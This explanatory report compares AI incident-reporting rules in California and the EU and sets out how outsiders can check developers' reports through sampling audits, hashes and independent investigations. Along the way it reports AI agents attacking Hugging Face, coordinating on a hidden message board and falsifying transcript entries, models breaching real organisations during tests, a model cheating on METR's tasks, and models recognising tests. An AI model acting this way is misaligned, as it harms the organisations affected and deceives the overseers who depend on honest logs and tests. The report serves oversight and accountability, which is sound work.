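Another gap, according to CalMatters, is that the law doesn't cover AI systems that governments use to score people for benefits or accuse them of fraud. Nobody would have to report a repeat of Michigan's false fraud findings through the portal.

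### Europe's two reporting duties

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A voluntary code of practice turns that phrase into deadlines. The text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and it asks for much more detail than California does:

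| | California | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer learns that its model was involved |
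| Contents | Four brief items | Harm, victims, chain of events and the model's role, with a root cause analysis later |
| Updates | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Public access | None, apart from the combined yearly summary | Confidential |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |

Developers who follow the code must also state which facts they don't yet have. That makes it harder to keep describing an incident as mild, because officials can compare each version of the report with the last one and with the victim's account.

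Under the code, developers should also look for incidents they may have missed. They should check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users how to report problems. But a developer may put several similar incidents into one report, so there can be fewer reports than incidents.

Penalties differ too. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to report or for materially false statements about compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a developer thinks an omission has a 10% chance of being discovered, the expected fine is at most $100,000. Article 101 of the AI Act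 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to a request for information.

The EU's second duty requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire, to report serious incidents. It was due to start in August 2026, but Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, the makers don't have to report serious incidents under that part of the Act.

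### How three incidents in 2026 came to light

The disclosure dates suggest that developers' biggest problem was finding out what their own systems had done:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | First disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models | From April | Late July | Anthropic, 30 July |
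| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help from OpenAI. According to KQED, it found more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Its records showed that an attack had happened and roughly how large it was, which no developer had reported. But the public announcement on 16 July did not identify OpenAI as the source. OpenAI made that connection four days later, so the full account needed evidence from both companies.

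A strict deadline would not have revealed the incident sooner. If the EU's five-day limit had applied and OpenAI had no earlier suspicion, the five days would have started on 20 July and the report would have been due on 25 July, nine days after Hugging Face told the public.

Anthropic's case is different because the company already had the evidence. An Anthropic employee told the California hearing that the Hugging Face attack had prompted the company to review about 141,000 logs from its own tests. It found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Some of the breaches dated back to April, so at least one had gone unreported for about three months. Anthropic disclosed them within about ten days of finding them. A fine for hiding incidents would have made little difference, because the company didn't know about the breaches until it reviewed the logs.

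Random audits would probably have missed these breaches. If each one appeared in a single log, a random sample of 1,000 logs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, auditors would have needed to draw about 89,000 of the 141,000 logs. Auditors should search every log when events are this rare and serious. Software could first list each test that contacted a computer outside the company.

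OpenAI took longer with the incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It learned of the access at least a month after it happened, then took at least ten more days to tell the government. The first delay again suggests that nobody had looked in the right place. A reporting deadline could shorten the second.

These three cases can't show how often developers overlook incidents, because they include only incidents that somebody eventually found. In July KQED named Meta among the developers that had disclosed nothing similar, and warned that their silence didn't prove nothing had happened. By 10 August Snow had listed Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a company whose AI had broken into a real business.

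The absence of a report from a developer is weak evidence that it had no such incident, even under fairly generous assumptions. Suppose 30% of developers have such an incident in a given year, and those developers discover and disclose it 40% of the time. A developer that reports nothing still has about a 20% chance of having had one.

### Why developers leave incidents out

The remedy for an omitted incident depends on whether the developer didn't know about it, wasn't legally required to report it, or preferred not to disclose it.

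Log searches and reports from the people affected both help with the first, but neither is enough alone. Snow said that some of the businesses had no idea what was happening, and a company that hasn't noticed a breach can't report it.

A lower reporting threshold would also capture near misses. Wei and Heim define incidents to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. Snow told legislators that OpenAI had seen similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If the law had required developers to report near misses, the state might have had a warning.

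The third reason is mostly fear of lawsuits. McGregor points out that a company with a detailed record of harm may have to hand it over to people suing it, so the companies that best understand their failures have the most reason not to write them down. American aviation reduces this fear by limiting how regulators can use pilots' reports. The EU code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't by itself stop a plaintiff's lawyer from using the facts in the report.

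McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This could lead companies to record more incidents, but the records might be bland and leave out the cause, making them little use for verification. He recommends that governments begin with security incidents, where companies are already used to sharing information. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would create a path to federal reporting that is voluntary at first.

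Whistleblowers are the best check on deliberate concealment, since employees may know about an incident that left no trace outside the company. California protects certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel at the EU's AI Office because they thought existing legal protections were too limited.

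The tools that work against mass fraud add very little to checking reports of AI incidents. The chairs expected the EU's duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Officials can recognise a company such as OpenAI without device fingerprints, and a digit test needs far more numbers than a handful of reports would contain.

Understatement is harder to detect than a false identity. At the hearing, an OpenAI employee said the company had found no evidence of "broad" access to Hugging Face's customer data, which does not rule out limited access. The Anthropic employee first said that the company's models had believed they were still inside a test exercise, and later that Claude had realised it had internet access. Both statements may be true, but they give different impressions of what went wrong, and an official would need the logs to choose between them.

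### One event, five reports

An invented example shows how an administrator could combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose an AI agent deletes delivery records at a parcel company on 3 March, and five reports arrive:

| Reporter | Filed | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel company | 3 March | Its server log lists 12,000 deletions between 02:14 and 02:41 GMT |
| Contractor using the agent | 4 March | At about 9 pm on 2 March, New York time, the agent deleted files he hadn't asked it to touch |
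| First news site | 5 March | "AI hackers" stole 1.2 million records, according to an unnamed source |
| Second news site | 5 March | The same story, citing the first site |
| Developer | 20 March | An agent "affected a limited number of records"; its log lists 11,870 successful deletions |

The administrator first converts the times to one time zone. Nine in the evening in New York is 2 am the next day in London, so the contractor's date is consistent with the server log, and a difference of 14 minutes is normal when someone reports a time from memory. Comparing only the dates would have made his report look like a separate event.

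The two logs contain the same long, random request numbers, which no news site had printed. Two unrelated events would almost never share these numbers, so they are much stronger evidence of a link between the logs than a matching date. The first news site names the parcel company and the day, which is enough to link its story to the incident. The second site only repeats the first, so its report adds no evidence.

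The administrator can now record what is known and what isn't:

| Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did the records disappear? | Both logs | Confirmed |
| Did the agent delete them? | Matching request numbers | Confirmed for 11,870 |
| What happened to the other 130? | Only the parcel company's log | Unexplained |
| Did the contractor ask for the deletion? | Only his own account | Unconfirmed |
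| Did anyone steal data? | One unnamed source | Unconfirmed |
| When did the developer know? | It says 6 March, but the parcel company emailed it on 3 March | Disputed |

The dispute over when the developer knew matters if there is a 15-day deadline. The developer reported on time if the count starts on 6 March (14 days) but late if it starts on 3 March (17 days). The administrator should ask when someone at the developer opened the email and whether it gave enough detail to identify the agent.

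To find out whether the contractor caused the deletion, the administrator needs the contractor's instructions to the agent. The developer probably has them, but it has an interest in blaming him. The contractor should therefore have a chance to compare the developer's copy with his own.

The figure of 1.2 million deleted records is worth flagging because it is 100 times the number in the server log. The source may have confused the size of the whole database with the number of deleted records. Unless the administrator learns where the figure came from, it stays recorded with the news report as an unsupported claim. This one doubtful number is not a reason to reject the report, because its account of where and when the event happened agrees with the logs.

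Each log supplies information the other lacks. From the developer's short statement alone, the public would learn only that an agent had affected "a limited number of records". The parcel company's log shows the deletions, but on its own it can't establish whether the agent, the contractor or an intruder with his password made them.

If a second parcel company reports similar deletions a week later, the administrator should give that event its own number and link it to the first.

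## How can outsiders check the test and audit data that AI developers report?

The parcel company could question the developer's account because it had its own log, but usually nobody else has a log when a developer tests its own model. Developers publish test scores, safety findings and figures on how they use their models internally, and outsiders often have little to compare them with. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that public evidence on how far AI has automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Stanford HAI (2026) found that the most capable models are now the least transparent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or training time for several of the largest models.

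### How accurate numbers can mislead

A developer can mislead people without publishing any false numbers. Suppose a model averages 60% on a 100-question test, with scores varying by chance between runs. The best of ten runs will be about 67% or 68%, and a developer could truthfully report that score. Test settings, such as the number of attempts allowed per problem, matter even more. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time. A developer could also run 20 safety tests and describe only the 15 that went well.

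How a test is scored can matter most. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

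GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result under three rules:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
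| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A time horizon can jump like this because it depends on where the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose that in 100 attempts at long tasks, a model succeeds without cheating 40 times, fails 30 times and cheats 30 times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40% and these tasks are beyond its horizon. They fall within its horizon if the tester excludes the attempts with cheating, which raises the rate to 57%, or counts cheating as success, which raises it to 70%.

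METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, partly because of benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. An independent assessment can therefore rest partly on the developer's own data.

### A company's model rates the company's work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is harder to check because it describes work inside the company. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents, then grouped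 them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

Whether Claude led a task or collaborated on it is a matter of judgement, and a small bias could change the result considerably. If Claude really led 15% of the work and the rating model wrongly counted 13% of the rest as led by Claude, the index would show 26%. A constant bias of that size can't explain the whole rise, because it would have pushed the February figure well above 1%. To explain the whole rise, the bias would have to have grown, perhaps because more tasks are now borderline.

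Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Outsiders could test the ratings by having people rate 400 randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's answers, which would give a margin of error of about four percentage points. Outsiders would also need to know each task's weight in the index, since leading many small tasks is different from leading a few large ones.

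Some measures depend less on judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that include the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than labour. An auditor could check that share against invoices and payroll, which are third-party records or close to them.

### Comparing a developer's documents

The easiest check is whether a developer's published figures agree with each other. Anthropic uses an automated system to review its agents' work afterwards. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, and Raj reports that it flags about 100,000 a week, which together imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Anthropic also said that it had analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. If that was roughly all of them, an average transcript would contain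 only two to five decisions, which seems very few for an agent doing research. The mismatch is worth asking the company about, but it doesn't show that any of the figures is wrong, because Anthropic may have analysed only some of the decisions or split long tasks into many transcripts.

Different definitions can also make consistent figures look contradictory. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. In November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Anthropic was describing the speed of its research, while METR was describing how fast its models improved. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's estimate also ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, so both statements could be true.

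A careful reader can also find conclusions that a developer's evidence doesn't support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though it did not show that the conclusion was false. One problem was that a survey of how staff used the company's models had a small sample and insufficiently detailed questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material it had beyond the public version: five passages that Anthropic had removed, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

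### Repeating the test

An outsider who reruns the test doesn't have to trust the developer's choice of runs, settings or scoring rule. For METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided both the final model and a version without its usual guardrails, along with access to the model's raw reasoning. Someone who tested only the public product would have had less evidence.

When an outsider repeats a developer's test, the new test can have the same weaknesses. METR saw the model reason about being in a test. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass both the developer's test and the outsider's, then behave differently in actual use.

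Outsiders also can't repeat a test on a model they can't access. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an internal OpenAI model, which OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted, and outside investigators could not query it. Outsiders can't reproduce figures on internal use at all, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that these figures require direct evidence from within AI companies.

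### Auditing a random sample of records

With access to the raw records, an auditor can check what happened in the original tests. Reading all of them is usually impossible, but a random sample can put a limit on how common failures are. If a share *p* of the records contain a failure, the chance that *n* randomly chosen records are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the number of clean records needed to exclude a failure rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence:

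*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*)

| Failure rate to exclude | Records needed, all clean |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

To exclude a low failure rate with 95% confidence, an auditor needs to check a number of records roughly equal to three divided by the rate. This rule applies only if he finds no failures. Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 records. If he plans to allow one failure, he needs 473. If he overlooks half of the failures, he needs 598 records with no failures found.

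A low rate can still mean a large number of failures. Raj reports that Anthropic's monitor blocked 0.002% of the billion or so agent decisions from August, which is about 21,000. That figure counts flagged actions and doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the monitor let through. If an auditor checked 2,995 randomly chosen decisions that the monitor had allowed and found nothing wrong, there could still be nearly a million bad ones. To rule out even 20,000 bad decisions, the auditor would need to check about 150,000 and find nothing wrong.

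Anthropic also escalates about 50 transcripts a week to human reviewers, but this is a risk-based audit of the highest-priority cases, so it can't replace a random sample.

### Why the developer must not choose the sample

The calculation fails if the developer picks the records. Suppose a developer has 100,000 records and 2% of them contain failures. If the auditor draws 299 at random, the chance that all of them are clean is only about 0.2%. If the developer instead hands over 299 clean records, the auditor will find no failures and could wrongly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%.

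Letting the auditor draw the sample doesn't help if the developer has already removed records. If it deletes 1,900 of the 2,000 failures first, a random sample of 299 has about a 74% chance of containing no failures. A developer may do this without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by routinely discarding crashed runs, which may be the runs in which something went wrong.

A cryptographic hash can make later deletions and changes visible. It is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. To use it in an audit:

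1. The developer calculates a hash for each record as soon as a test ends.
2. It combines the hashes into a single one that depends on every record and their order.
3. It publishes the combined hash and the number of records, or gives them to someone independent.
4. Only then does the auditor choose which records to see, using random numbers that the developer could not have predicted.
5. The auditor recalculates the hashes and compares them with the published one.

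A developer can publish hashes of its test and audit records, and an auditor can later ask for some of the records and check them against the hashes. If the developer has changed or removed a record since publication, the hashes won't match. The developer also can't prepare a clean set in advance, because it doesn't know which records the auditor will ask for. A hash doesn't reveal what a record says, so publishing it doesn't give away secrets.

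A hash of the test records can reveal only changes made after the developer calculates it. It won't reveal that a record was false from the start, or that the developer left out a bad run. To detect missing runs, the auditor needs an independent count, perhaps from computing bills or the system that launches the tests. If the bills show 1,000 runs and the hash covers 940, the developer needs to account for the other 60.

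### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The outside investigation of the July attack shows how much the choice of records can matter. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation.

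On the first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received another 200 or so, along with a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had used. OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That is a sensible way to find important cases, but the investigators couldn't tell how much the search had missed.

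To find out, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the authors of only three among their 285 or so transcripts. A more detailed search by OpenAI found the authors of six of the fifteen. Because fifteen messages is a very small sample, OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300. It traced 25% of them and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

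OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the earlier set, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and linked 99 to agents in the larger collection. They concluded that those agents produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone rules out only shares below about 95%, so "well over" slightly overstates what it can prove. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

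Health inspectors used the same method when they started with patients to find incidents missing from hospital reports. It worked here because the message board was a separate record of what the agents had done. If the investigators had accepted the first transcripts as complete, they would have based their report on less than a third of the activity.

With the larger collection, the investigators confirmed that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be seeking information about how the test was scored more than the answers. The investigators found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human.

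On the third visit, the investigators also discovered that some transcripts contained false entries. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command or result from the real one, and at least 96 transcripts (about 7%) contained clear examples of this. Those examples were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. A hash would not have exposed the false entries, because they were already false when the system first recorded them.

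OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained enough access to its systems to alter messages fairly easily. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed much but couldn't exclude it. They could have checked if the system had sent a hash of the board to a separate computer every hour.

Scale was the most serious limitation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators' agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

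OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims, so their findings are not an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

### Direct access to staff and systems

The investigators at OpenAI could question researchers and request data, but they couldn't search the company's systems themselves. METR had more time and a wider range of evidence at Anthropic, where it spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's report, lists training data, computing use, test results for unreleased models and interviews among the evidence.

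Access to a company's internal records and staff is the strongest check because outsiders can compare a published figure with several records and with what staff say in private. It is also the only practical way to learn about work that the company has never described. But employees may be careful about what they tell visitors, and the company can still decide which databases to mention.

Keeping outside evaluators at a company permanently would make it harder for the company to leave out test results, because evaluators who are there when a test runs can see which results are later missing. Raj reports that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor important measures. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, so the evaluators should probably rotate.

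### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, although it used free computing credits worth about $400,000. Not being paid removes one obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs companies to invite it back. Its investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would not face the same pressure.

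Contracts can also let developers block outside evaluators from publishing their findings. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR said that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, and METR warned that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

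The US government has mostly left these arrangements to the companies. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). If each company picks and pays its own auditor, an auditor who finds too many problems could lose the client. A public body could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself.

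The scope of an audit matters as much as who carries it out. According to The Decoder, METR's July 2026 proposal for investigating incidents covers how the agents behaved, whether they would have done worse in other circumstances, what in the model's training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation at OpenAI left out the questions that matter most for preventing another attack: what caused the behaviour, whether the remedy would work, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

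### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. METR thinks it reasonable for them to review a report so that it doesn't accidentally reveal trade secrets. After Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's November report, its co-founder Sam McCandlish gave another reason. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his view that explaining what was speeding up Anthropic's research would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

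Redaction affected the two investigations very differently. OpenAI limited METR to 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

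That is a particular weakness here because METR also said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic could give a second organisation the same access and ask it to reach a conclusion before seeing METR's. If the two agreed, the public would have more reason to trust the result, and Anthropic would not have to publish any secrets.

McCandlish's argument is strongest for evidence that would help competitors now, but much of that evidence will be less useful to them in a year or two. Anthropic could publish a hash of the unredacted report immediately and release the full text later. Anyone could then use the hash to confirm that the text was the version METR had written.
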